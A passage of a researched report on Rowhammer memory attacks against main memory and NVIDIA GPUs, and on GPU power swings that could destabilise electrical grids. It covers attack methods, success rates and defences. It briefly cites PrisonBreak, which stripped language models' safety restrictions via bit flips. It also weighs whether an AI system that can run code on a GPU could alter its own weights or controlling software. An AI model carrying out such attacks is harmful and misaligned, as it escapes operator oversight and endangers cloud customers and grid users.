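*TRRespass* (2020) showed that an attacker can overwhelm this tracking by opening many rows, most of them decoys. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so it tracks the decoys and fails to protect the neighbours of the rows that matter to the attack. The team wrote a program that searched for effective combinations of rows without information about how a particular chip worked, and it found them on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules and 5 of 13 phones. The vulnerable modules came from all three major manufacturers, which together had over 95% of the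 market.

In *TRRespass*, the program opened decoys and important rows equally often. *Blacksmith* (Jattke and colleagues, 2021) opened the important rows more often. According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), this flipped bits on a wider range of devices and caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte, or about one bit in 16,000. Lin and colleagues have since applied the same idea to graphics memory.

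### Error-correcting memory

Most servers use ECC memory, which stores extra bits with each block of data. The usual version can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. If three or more are wrong, it may miss the error or change a bit that was right, so the computer continues with corrupted data.

ECC makes an attack much harder because most blocks that contain weak cells have only one. Kim and colleagues counted them in their most vulnerable module, using 64-bit blocks:

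| Weak cells in the block | Number of blocks | What ordinary ECC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,709,721 | Corrects the error |
| 2 | 181,856 | Detects it but cannot correct it |
| 3 | 2,248 | May miss it |
| 4 | 18 | May miss it |

Only about one affected block in 4,400 could defeat the error-correcting code without being detected, but a two-gigabyte module still had more than 2,000 such blocks. The attacker also has to avoid the far more common double errors, because a computer often stops when it detects an error it cannot correct. Less vulnerable modules had far fewer weak cells to exploit. One from another manufacturer had 42 blocks with two weak cells and none with more.

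Seaborn and Dullien saw no bit flips on the desktop computers they tried, perhaps because error-correcting code (ECC) memory was hiding them. Cojocar and colleagues defeated ECC on DDR3 in 2019, and Lin and colleagues note that other teams have since done so on DDR4. DDR5 adds on-chip error correction, which the latest attacks have also overcome. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that engineers did not design these codes for security, so they can't reliably detect deliberate errors. Google also expects memory encryption to offer little protection unless the computer can verify that the encrypted data has not changed.

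### Phoenix and DDR5

DDR5 resisted Rowhammer for several years. According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, researchers at ETH Zurich had some success attacking it in 2024, but only with certain AMD processors and not on every module.

*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of ETH Zurich and Google, worked out how TRR operates in some DDR5 chips. Its coverage has fewer gaps than in DDR4, and they are spread over a much longer period. To exploit them, a program has to stay synchronized with the memory through thousands of refreshes. Earlier attacks lost synchronization whenever they missed a refresh, but Phoenix detects the miss and adjusts its timing.

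The team made the attack public in September 2025. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested, and the fastest exploit gained full control of a desktop computer with default settings in 109 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* also gives a time of 5 minutes 19 seconds, so 109 seconds is not necessarily typical.

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, and the team used one generation of AMD processor. They chose one manufacturer because working out each TRR design takes a lot of effort, and according to SecurityWeek, they warned that other manufacturers' modules may not be safe either. The result is strong evidence about SK Hynix memory from the period tested, but it does not show what share of DDR5 computers is vulnerable.

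| Work | Memory tested | Devices with flips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 129 DDR3 modules | 110 | 85% |
| Seaborn and Dullien | 29 laptops with DDR3 | 15 | 52% |
| *TRRespass* | 42 DDR4 modules | 13 | 31% |
| *TRRespass* | 13 phones | 5 | 38% |
| Phoenix | 15 DDR5 modules | 15 | 100% |

The shares depend on the attack method as well as the memory. *TRRespass* used an automatic search across many products, while the Phoenix team tailored its attack to one manufacturer's design. Modules that withstood *TRRespass* may still have been vulnerable, since Blacksmith later succeeded on more devices.

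The share of modules open to attack also depends on the target. Solca (2025), in *Researchers discover critical DDR5 RAM vulnerability codenamed Phoenix that avoids Rowhammer mitigations*, reports that the bit flips allowed attacks on page tables on all the modules, on another virtual machine's encryption keys on 73% of them, and on sudo, a Linux program that grants administrator rights, on 33%. These are the shares of modules with a suitable weak cell, not the chances that an attempt succeeds.

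Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix on the test machine but slowed the machine by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek. Solca warns that raising the rate can also corrupt data and make a computer unstable, which is surprising because more frequent refreshing should make the stored charge more secure. The slowdown is better documented than these problems. A future attack that needs fewer openings could also overcome the higher rate, as happened on Seaborn and Dullien's laptop.

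### Counting every opening

Marazzi and colleagues conclude that future memory needs a counter for every row. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, has approved such a method, per-row activation counting (PRAC), which Google helped define. The memory counts how often each row opens and alerts the rest of the system when a count gets too high, so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows in time.

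Decoys do not work against this, because each row has its own counter and opening more rows only adds to their own counts. The limit still has to be low enough to protect the weakest cells. The designers also have to allow for attacks such as Half-Double, in which activity affects rows two places away as well as immediate neighbours.

*Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) cites a DDR5 chip design with tracking for every row, which engineers presented in 2023. Google wrote in September 2025 that current DDR5 systems did not support PRAC, and expected it in upcoming versions of DDR5 and in LPDDR6, the next standard for phones and other portable devices. There are no known public figures for its adoption in 2026. Existing computers will lack it until their owners replace the hardware, because a software update cannot add counters to a memory chip.

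### How demanding are the preconditions?

A Rowhammer exploit that succeeds in the laboratory may not work against every computer. One sceptic, in an online discussion of AI and hardware security, argued that the attacker must be able to run code on the target, know its exact hardware and software, and have minutes to days without interruption. The attack would also fail if the target crashed, repaired its memory quickly, or compared its results with those of duplicate hardware.

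The need to run code on the target is a real barrier for an outsider, but not for a program that the operators have installed. On ordinary computers, getting someone to open a web page can be enough. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) lists two such attacks, SMASH from 2021 and Posthammer from 2025. A device that runs only fixed code from read-only memory would not give an attacker this opportunity. Researchers have also caused bit flips by sending network traffic to a computer, in an attack called Nethammer, but the sceptic points out that the sender cannot control where the flips occur.

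The published results only partly support the claim that an attacker must know the exact hardware. Seaborn and Dullien found flips by choosing memory addresses at random, and *TRRespass* searched without knowing how the chips worked. Both programs could learn what they needed by testing the machine they ran on. But the *TRRespass* search failed on more than two-thirds of the DDR4 modules it was tried on, and Phoenix depended on a detailed study of one manufacturer's chips. Google also says that an attacker needs an in-depth understanding of the target's memory system. The attacker can do this study in advance on another computer with the same parts, which requires knowing the type of hardware but not earlier access to the target.

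An attacker needs less detailed knowledge of the software when the target is a common one. Page tables exist on nearly every general-purpose computer, and they were also the target that worked on the most modules in the Phoenix tests. Seaborn and Dullien noted that once a program can edit its page table, it can take over the machine without knowing how the operating system arranges its internal data. It would still need to know the page table's format, which depends on the type of processor. Kaspersky agrees with the sceptic that detailed knowledge of the software is necessary, and this is true of an attack on a particular program such as sudo.

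The reported times for complete attacks and first flips range from 109 seconds to about 40 minutes, so the experiments do not show that attacks generally need days of uninterrupted time. Each flip has to happen between two refreshes, which are at most 64 milliseconds apart on DDR3. The longer times come mostly from searching for suitable weak cells, and a program can spread this search over several sessions because the cells stay in the same place. Other programs using the same memory could still slow the attack, and the published exploits provide little evidence about busy machines.

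A long search also gives defenders time to notice the attack. Hammering produces an unusual burst of reads that reach the memory chips, and modern processors can count such reads. Seaborn and Dullien detected aggressive hammering this way even when the computer was busy with other work. They did not know how often the method would raise false alarms or what the computer should do after a detection, and they expected attackers to find ways around it.

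Some computers scrub their memory, periodically reading all of it and correcting single-bit errors. This prevents separate errors from building up in the same block over hours or days. It offers less protection if several bits in a block flip between two refreshes, because the error may already be too large to correct when the scrubber reaches it. A device with very little memory could scrub it much more often, as the sceptic suggests, leaving an attacker less time to use a flip.

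Crashes are a serious risk, but the published exploits reduce it by testing weak cells on the attacker's own data before putting anything important there. Kaspersky warns that missing the target by a bit or two can crash the system. ECC increases this risk, since double errors are much more common than the triple errors an attacker needs. The papers give more detail on successful attacks and their times than on crashes, so it is hard to say how many attempts would alert the operators.

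The sceptic's strongest condition is that the target has no duplicate hardware. Some aircraft and spacecraft use three computers that do the same work and vote on the result. Weak memory cells are in different places on different modules, so the same program would flip different bits in each computer, and the other two would outvote any one that went wrong. None of the exploits described here had to overcome this protection. But researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on ordinary desktops and servers, which don't check their work this way.

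## Rowhammer on graphics processors

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. A GPU usually sits on its own card and has its own memory, which holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The attacks on main memory did not reach this memory, and nobody had published a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card until 2025.

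Gaming and workstation cards mostly use GDDR memory. The accelerators in AI data centres, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Every published attack that has flipped bits on a graphics card did so on GDDR6, the generation before the current GDDR7.

### Why graphics memory was harder to attack

Rowhammer works on GDDR6 in the same way as on main memory, but the program has less time between refreshes on a graphics card. The RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds. A single read takes around 300 nanoseconds, four to five times as long as a read from main memory. NVIDIA also does not disclose how addresses map to rows, and even an administrator cannot see the physical addresses.

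Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, overcame the slow reads by making many of them in parallel, as GPUs are designed to do. They opened rows nearly 500,000 times per refresh interval, about five times as often as with one read at a time. They measured small differences in read time to find out which addresses shared a part of the memory.

The card also had a form of target row refresh (TRR), so the program had to use most of its openings on decoys. This left about 16,000 openings for each row, and the weakest cell needed 12,300 to flip. Because this margin was narrow, the team found only eight flips after hammering four memory banks, about 1% of the card's memory, for 30 hours each.

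### One flip in a model's weights

Eight flips were enough to ruin an image-recognition model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, in a format that works like scientific notation:

w = ± 2^(E − 15) · (1 + M/1024)

Here w is the weight, E is a five-bit exponent and M is a ten-bit fraction. If the weight is smaller than 1, the highest bit of E is 0. Changing that bit to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which then dominates the calculations that use it. Flipping a bit of M changes the weight by at most half, and usually by much less.

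Lin and colleagues tested four of their eight bit flips on five well-known image classifiers. For each result, they made 50 attempts, moving the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the largest drop in accuracy. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit the mantissa and made almost no difference. With one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy almost all the accuracy. The attack did not work on models with 32-bit weights because none of the eight flips fell in the right position.

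This attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a card, as customers of some cloud services do. Error-correcting code (ECC) must also be off, and the memory software must give the victim a block that the attacker has just released. Some data-centre cards can divide their memory so that no two customers share a bank, which prevents this form of the attack.

Bit flips can also do subtler damage than destroying a model's accuracy. The 2025 paper *PrisonBreak* reports removing the safety restrictions of large language models with at most 25 chosen flips.

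### From the graphics card to the host computer

In 2026, three further attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, gained control of the host, the computer that contains the card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that researchers announced GPUBreach on 3 April, shortly after the other two.

All three attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record where a program's data is and are stored in the GPU's own memory. As on an ordinary processor, a bit flip in the right entry can let a program edit its own page table and reach all of the card's memory. The attacker first has to get the driver, the privileged software that operates the card, to place a page table over a weak cell. NVIDIA's driver normally keeps the first page tables away from users' data, and each team had to find a way around this.

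An entry in a GPU page table also records whether the page is in the card's memory or the host's, because GPUs regularly exchange data with the host. A program that can edit its own entries can therefore point one to host memory. The GPU then reads or writes that memory directly, bypassing the processor's page tables, which would have blocked the request.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, describes using this method to read and write all of the host's memory. It also reports tests of 25 cards from two generations. Nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable, so the eight flips in the first paper did not come from one defective card. *GeForge*, by Wan, describes an attack on the page directory, the record that points to the page tables. A single flip there was enough to gain control of the card's memory. According to Tom's Hardware, GeForge produced 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171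 on an RTX 3060, a much cheaper gaming card.

An attacker who controls the card can do serious harm without ever reaching the host. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) copied secret encryption keys from another program on the same card. The keys stayed in memory for less than a millisecond, and the attack recovered 44 of them in 1,000 tries. The team also copied the weights of a running language model. They also changed one instruction in a mathematical library that many AI programs use, which reduced the accuracy of the same five image classifiers to about 0.1%. Checking the weights would not reveal this change, because it did not alter them.

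### What the IOMMU does and does not stop

The usual defence against a malicious or faulty card is the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off, because when it is on, changing a page-table entry is not enough to give the GPU access to the whole host. Schneier on Security reports that the IOMMU is off by default in the computer's firmware settings, so this requirement rules out fewer machines than it might seem to. Tom's Hardware writes that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled, which gets the condition backwards.

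GPUBreach works with the IOMMU enabled. The driver and the GPU pass messages through buffers in host memory, and the IOMMU must let the GPU write to them for the card to work. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver, which runs on the CPU with full privileges, used values from the GPU without checking them. By supplying a false message length, they made the driver overwrite some of its own data. They used this overwrite to change other memory in the operating system and give their program administrator rights.

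The IOMMU worked as designed and prevented the GPU from writing outside the permitted buffers, but it does not control what the driver does with their contents. The attack also needs some information about where the operating system keeps its data, which the team assumed an attacker could get through a separate leak.

NVIDIA could block this last step in software by making the driver check every value it receives from the card. That would protect the host without new hardware, but the attacker would still control the card and everything on it. Keeping page tables in a separate area of the card's memory would help earlier in the attack, because the attacker could no longer place them between rows that their program can open.

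### GPUThor

The first four attacks opened the decoys about as often as the important rows. On ordinary processors, *Blacksmith* had produced far more flips by favouring the important rows. This is difficult on a GPU, which saves time by merging repeated requests for the same row into one opening. In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin and colleagues found how to prevent this merging, and also that TRR on these cards acts much less often than earlier work had assumed. Using both findings, they could open an important row up to 110,000 times per refresh interval, nearly seven times as often as in *GPUHammer* and about nine times as often as needed to flip the weakest cell.

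They tested four models of workstation card with ECC off, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

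The paper reports 500 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer, but these headline figures compare its result on the A5000 with earlier results on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer. On the A5000, the GPUHammer method found 658 flips and GPUThor found 94,389, or 143 times as many. The figure for GDDRHammer may also be too low, since Hu and colleagues themselves report around 2,000 flips per gigabyte. The increase is still very large, and it shortens the attack. With ECC off, GPUThor needed about a minute to find a usable flip and take control.

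### Why correcting one error is not enough

Before GPUThor, switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory protection stopped all known Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards, because the bit flips were so sparse that two almost never fell in the same block. ECC on these cards corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. A small code with the same ability stores four copies of each bit, so its only valid words are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000 and an attacker flips some of the bits.

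| Bits flipped | Word in memory | What the code does | Data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Changes it to 0000, the nearest valid word | Correct |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid words are equally near | Known to be wrong |
| 3 | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, the nearest valid word | Wrong, with no warning |

When three bits flip in one block, the ECC adds a fourth error by changing another bit. Lin and colleagues observed this on a real card, where the ECC recorded the change as a successful correction.

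Across the four cards with ECC off, the team found 387 blocks of 16 bytes with two bit flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both blocks with three. These counts show the errors ECC would have had to handle, but they do not come from a test of ECC. The cloud provider that supplied the A5000 did not let customers turn ECC on.

In a direct test on the team's own A6000 with ECC on, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it did not recognise as an uncorrectable error. The triple flip was in a usable position and gave the attacker full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on.

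Double flips are also dangerous because the card takes about 10 milliseconds after detecting one to stop the running programs, which can keep using the corrupted data until then. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions that would suit the attack. The team could take over the host in under a millisecond, but only with the IOMMU off.

| Attack on an A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
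| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, double flip | On | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, triple flip | On | On | Control of the host |

ECC makes the attack much slower. Finding suitable flips took about four days, after which the attack itself took less than two minutes. The evidence comes from one card and, for the triple flip, from one block. Separate groups have flipped bits on the A6000, but there is no known independent test of GPUThor's results with ECC.

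Lin and colleagues infer that NVIDIA's secret error-correcting code uses eight check bits for each 128 bits of data, correcting any single flip and detecting any double flip. This needs a small correction, because doing both for 128 bits takes at least nine check bits. Either the real layout is different or the code misses some double flips, which would make it weaker than they assume.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a machine does not need this precision. The A6000 crashed about once an hour during the test with ECC on, and each crash required a reset. The team estimates that repeated crashes would make a cloud machine unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

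These crashes and a surge in corrected errors could alert the operators. The card also retires damaged rows, and within 18 hours one bank had used up all its spares, which makes the card eligible for replacement as defective. But the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a careful attacker can search for weak cells without causing crashes.

### NVIDIA's advice

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn on ECC. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* reports that the advice covered many server cards, including the A100, H100 and B200, as well as the workstation cards that researchers had attacked. The advice was reasonable at the time, because researchers had seen only single-bit flips on graphics cards, which ECC can correct.

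Many users had a reason to leave ECC off, because on the A6000 it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers offered workstation cards with ECC off by default.

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep the results private until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new security notice. It is unclear whether NVIDIA now recommends anything beyond ECC. Turning on ECC still helps because it lengthens the search from about a minute to days, but it is no longer a complete defence on these cards.

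The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a full solution would need error correction that handles several flips at once, or defences like those for DDR5. Giving each cloud customer a separate card would cost more and would protect customers from each other, but not the host, because the attacks on page tables also work when the attacker is the card's only user. The team plans to release its code on 15 November 2026.

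### High-bandwidth memory and GDDR7

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on an accelerator with HBM. These accelerators may still be vulnerable, because the only evidence of immunity is a few unsuccessful tests and, for the newest models, an argument about error correction.

| Memory | Cards | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Bits flipped |
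| GDDR6 and GDDR6X | RTX 3080 laptop, RTX 4090, A10, L4, L40 and others | Tested by the GPUHammer or GPUThor team, no flips |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30, A100 | Tested, no flips |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, B200 | No known test |
| GDDR7 | Recent gaming cards | Tested, not compromised |

GPUHammer reports no bit flips from hammering four banks of an A100. GPUThor tried its stronger method on one gigabyte of an A30's memory and also found none. Both tests used techniques developed for GDDR6, but these cards use HBM. HBM may have a different version of TRR, and an attack that bypasses one version can fail against another.

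A low count of bit flips can reflect a weak attack. On the same A6000 card, the GPUHammer method found 22 flips and GPUThor found 57,247, so the early results mostly reflected the limits of the attack. More directly, researchers who controlled HBM2 chips with special test equipment flipped bits after about 20,000 row openings. The cells in at least some HBM are therefore vulnerable, but it is not yet known whether a program on a complete accelerator can get past the other defences.

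The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the H100 and the RTX 5090, which uses GDDR7, "are not affected", and the GPUHammer project site answered the same question with "Currently, no". Both based this on the error correction built into the memory chips, which can repair single flips before the data reaches a program. It can also hide flips from researchers, so a test that finds none does not show that the cells are stable. On DDR5, the Phoenix attack has already overcome this kind of error correction. NVIDIA has been more cautious than the press reports, and suggested in its security notice that cards from several generations might be affected, including the H100's generation.

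Slightly more evidence exists for GDDR7. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tried to compromise cards with this memory and failed. That result covers only the cards they tested, and a better method could still succeed.

One advantage of the A100 and H100 data-centre accelerators is that, according to NVIDIA, an error the card cannot correct stops only the program that encounters it. This would limit attacks that try to crash the card for all users, but it would not help against a triple flip that the card wrongly treats as a corrected error.

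Few researchers test these GPUs, partly because of the cost. They can swap memory modules in an ordinary computer, but graphics memory is soldered to the card, so they have to buy or rent another GPU for each new sample. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA has not said whether GPUThor's method of taking over the host works on the A100.

### Who can start an attack

None of these attacks needs administrator rights or physical access. The attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the GPU, as any researcher or cloud customer does. GDDRHammer also assumes that the attacker can run unprivileged code on the host's processor, which the same account usually allows. An AI system that can write programs and run them on a GPU therefore already has the access these attacks require, although it would still need the skill and time to carry one out.

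A model that only produces text has little control over which memory the GPU reads, or in what order, because the operators' software determines both. The text can have some influence, for example in models that use different groups of weights for different words. But an attack on an A6000 has to open the same row at least 12,300 times within 23 milliseconds and also evade TRR. A model that produces 100 words a second chooses only two or three words in that time. The GPU also keeps recently used data in a cache, so repeated reads often never reach the memory chips. None of the published attacks works through a model's choice of words, and these numbers make it very unlikely that one could.

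The distinction depends on what happens to the text. If a person or another program runs code that the model has written, the model can run programs even though it outputs only text. The possible attacks then depend on the hardware that runs the code. A test environment without a GPU would rule out the attacks on graphics memory, but the code could still try to hammer the host's main memory. If the code runs on the same GPU as the model, a successful attack could change the model's weights or the software that controls it.

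## Computing loads that disturb the power supply

The covert channels and memory attacks described so far involve very little energy, because a sensitive receiver or a weak memory cell responds to a tiny disturbance. A program running on many GPUs at once can change a data centre's electricity draw by tens of megawatts in about a second. AI training does this unintentionally, and two security studies from 2026 examined whether someone could do it deliberately to disturb the grid.

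### Why GPUs draw power in step

To train a large model, developers spread the work over thousands of GPUs, each processing different data. At the end of every round, the GPUs exchange results so that they all update the model's weights in the same way. None can start the next round until the exchange is complete, so they all compute at the same time and then wait at the same time.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while computing and can fall close to its idle power during the exchange. When 10,000 machines work in step, their total power draw varies 10,000 times as much as one machine's. If they varied independently, their changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically vary only about 100 times as much as one machine's (the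 square root of 10,000).

In a large training job on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, most of the variation in power draw occurred at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Choukse and colleagues put the swings within a single data centre at tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 H100 GPUs switching between idle and full load in step. Each GPU draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle. With power supply losses included, the difference is 667 watts per GPU, or 66.7 megawatts in total.

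The power swing is over 3 million times the output of the 20-watt transmitter that Staat and colleagues used to reach a circuit board from outside. A computer's accidental radio emissions are much weaker than that transmitter, though no figure is known for the total radio power that memory or a monitor cable gives off in the covert-channel experiments, which report signal strength relative to noise at the receiver. The swing is also more than 10 million times the signal power in PowerHammer, which sent data over the mains with a current of about 20 milliamperes, or roughly 5 watts at 230 volts.

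### How regular swings build up

The generators on a grid turn in step. If one gets slightly ahead, its electrical connection to the others pulls it back, and it can overshoot and oscillate. Each such oscillation has a natural frequency, and a load that rises and falls at that frequency adds a little energy in every cycle, like someone pushing a child on a swing.

Friction and the generators' control systems remove energy, which engineers describe with the damping ratio, ζ. For a lightly damped oscillation, a regular push at the natural frequency eventually produces a movement larger than a steady push of the same strength by a factor of about:

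1 / (2ζ)

The factor is 10 at a damping ratio of 5% and 100 at 0.5%. If the damping ratio is negative, any small disturbance grows by itself until something limits it or equipment disconnects.

Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges in which this can happen. Below about 1 Hz, groups of generators at opposite ends of long transmission lines swing against each other. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same or neighbouring power stations do so. From about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz, the sections of a turbine's shaft twist against each other, which can eventually break the shaft. The swings measured during training fall mainly in the two lower ranges, but abrupt load changes also contain weaker components at multiples of their basic frequency, which can reach the shafts' range.

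Their example of a real oscillation is from January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida drove the grid with about 200 megawatts. The oscillation stopped only when operators took the unit out of service, but it caused no serious disruption. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a later case in which a data centre on the network of Dominion Energy, a US power company, caused sustained oscillations.

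### Smoothing the load

The simplest remedy is to give the GPUs extra work while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that runs extra matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted electricity and needed many processor cores to check the GPUs every millisecond. A fault in the extra work could also crash the training job. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software completely removed the training pulses on a large cluster.

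NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs can smooth their power draw in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power and limits how fast it may rise or fall. In a simulation based on the real H100 job, setting the minimum at 90% of the GPU's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so each GPU's draw can vary by 20% of its rated power. This would not satisfy a power company that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

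Batteries or capacitors in each rack waste much less energy, because they charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while they compute. They cost more and take up space, and covering the start and end of a job would require far more storage than covering the regular swings. Sudden starts are also hard for the grid because, according to NVIDIA, power stations can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU smoothing for the start and end of a job, though they tested the storage only in simulation.

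A site that runs several jobs can also start them at different times. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) reports that random start times reduced the typical variation in power from 0.93 to 0.55 megawatts, and carefully chosen ones reduced it to 0.49. This does not help when a single job fills the whole data centre.

### Bit2Watt and fast changes

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) considers a malicious customer who rents many GPUs and has no special permissions. The customer switches the GPUs between heavy and light work thousands of times a second. The target is a local power network that gets much of its electricity from solar panels or batteries. The panels and batteries supply power through inverters, electronic converters that have no heavy spinning parts to resist sudden changes.

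The attack takes advantage of how a GPU's power supply responds to changes in voltage. It keeps the power P constant, so the current I depends on the voltage V:

I = P / V

A load that uses a constant 2,250 watts draws 10 amperes at 225 volts and 11.5 amperes at 195 volts. When the voltage falls, the load draws more current, which pulls the voltage down further. This response reduces the network's damping. In a server room with about 100 GPUs, Ji and colleagues found that voltage changes of more than 10% altered the power by only about 1%.

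They also measured how fast six GPU models could vary their power draw. The fastest, a gaming card, reached 6,000 cycles per second with changes of 248 watts. An A100, which data centres use for AI, reached 5,000 cycles per second with changes of 135 watts. A modified training script produced larger but slower changes that were harder to control.

Ji and colleagues then built an 8-kilowatt network with six GPUs and a solar inverter. The computers' own power supplies absorbed most of the fast variation, but the battery backup unit converted some of it into slower disturbances. The voltage ripple inside that unit rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. The team did not report that the network became unstable.

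A simulated 1-megawatt network became unstable with 1,000 GPUs running exactly in step and 90% of the power coming through inverters. The damping ratio fell to −0.27, and current distortion reached 46.8%, compared with a recommended maximum of 13%.

The simulation may exaggerate the effect. The paper gives the GPUs' combined load as 50 kilowatts plus or minus 200, so at the low point of each cycle they would feed 150 kilowatts back into the network, which GPUs cannot do. The 400-kilowatt swing is also about twice what 1,000 of the modelled GPUs would produce at the measured 204 watts each.

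Exact timing is also difficult at these speeds. Ji and colleagues estimate that random timing errors of about 100 microseconds reduce the amplitude of a 2,000 Hz signal by about 20%. The 20% figure seems to describe only the drop in the peaks. The low points would rise by a similar amount, so the full swing would shrink by about 42%.

The paper's most dramatic result, a blackout affecting 81% of the load on a model of the European grid, also comes from simulation. It begins with a disturbance of 2% of the total load. On a grid that size, 2% is gigawatts, thousands of times more than the local network in the first simulation.

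### Rented Oscillations and slow changes

Alexakis and colleagues argue that a data centre's power electronics would absorb most of Bit2Watt's fast signals before they left the local network. The measurements on six GPUs partly support this. Alexakis and colleagues instead studied changes below 10 Hz, which pass through the electronics and can affect large generators.

The attacker rents many machines in one region under forged identities to get around per-customer rental limits. The machines run deliberately inefficient training jobs that alternate between computing and waiting. Each job looks legitimate but badly written. In tests on a single GPU, the power draw followed the intended pattern well below 2 Hz and stopped following it above about 5 Hz.

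The team also tried a small version on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers, with the institution's permission. They varied the load on several of its machines once a second and measured the mains voltage in their laboratory, about 1 kilometre away and connected to the same substation. The voltage began to rise and fall at the same rate by 0.2 volts, about 0.1% of ordinary mains voltage.

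This is the best direct evidence that a program can affect the grid outside its own building. The machines had ordinary processors because the GPUs were not yet available. The supercomputer reportedly has batteries and flywheels that smooth its load. The paper does not give the number of machines or the size of the power swing, so we cannot tell from this result how large an attack would have to be to cause harm.

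Alexakis and colleagues used simulations to study larger swings. Generators have controls that damp oscillations, but only within certain limits. The team added a 420-megawatt data centre to a standard model grid and reduced one generator's inertia by 30% to make the effect clearer. Large swings in the data centre's load pushed the controls to their limits, and that generator responded about nine times as strongly as a simpler calculation predicted. When the team removed the limits, the extra response disappeared.

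In another test, the researchers measured the power of 20 real computers, multiplied it by more than 100,000 to represent a 1-gigawatt data centre, and fed the result into a model of the Saudi grid. They did not report a blackout. The test assumes that the attacker controls the entire data centre and that millions of machines stay as well synchronised as the 20 measured.

| Study | Evidence | Scale | Result |
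|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Measured | Six GPUs on an 8 kW network | More ripple in the battery backup unit |
| Ji and colleagues | Simulated | 1,000 GPUs on a 1 MW network | Unstable, with a damping ratio of −0.27 |
| Alexakis and colleagues | Measured | Part of a supercomputer | 0.2-volt swing about 1 km away |
| Alexakis and colleagues | 20 real computers, scaled up in a simulated grid | 1 GW data centre | One generator's frequency varied by 0.067 Hz |

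### Could a customer control enough machines?

Price alone would not stop a wealthy attacker. Ji and colleagues cite rental prices of $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU per hour, so 100,000 GPUs would cost at most about $300,000 an hour. It would be much harder to find that many available GPUs in one region and rent them through false accounts without attracting attention.

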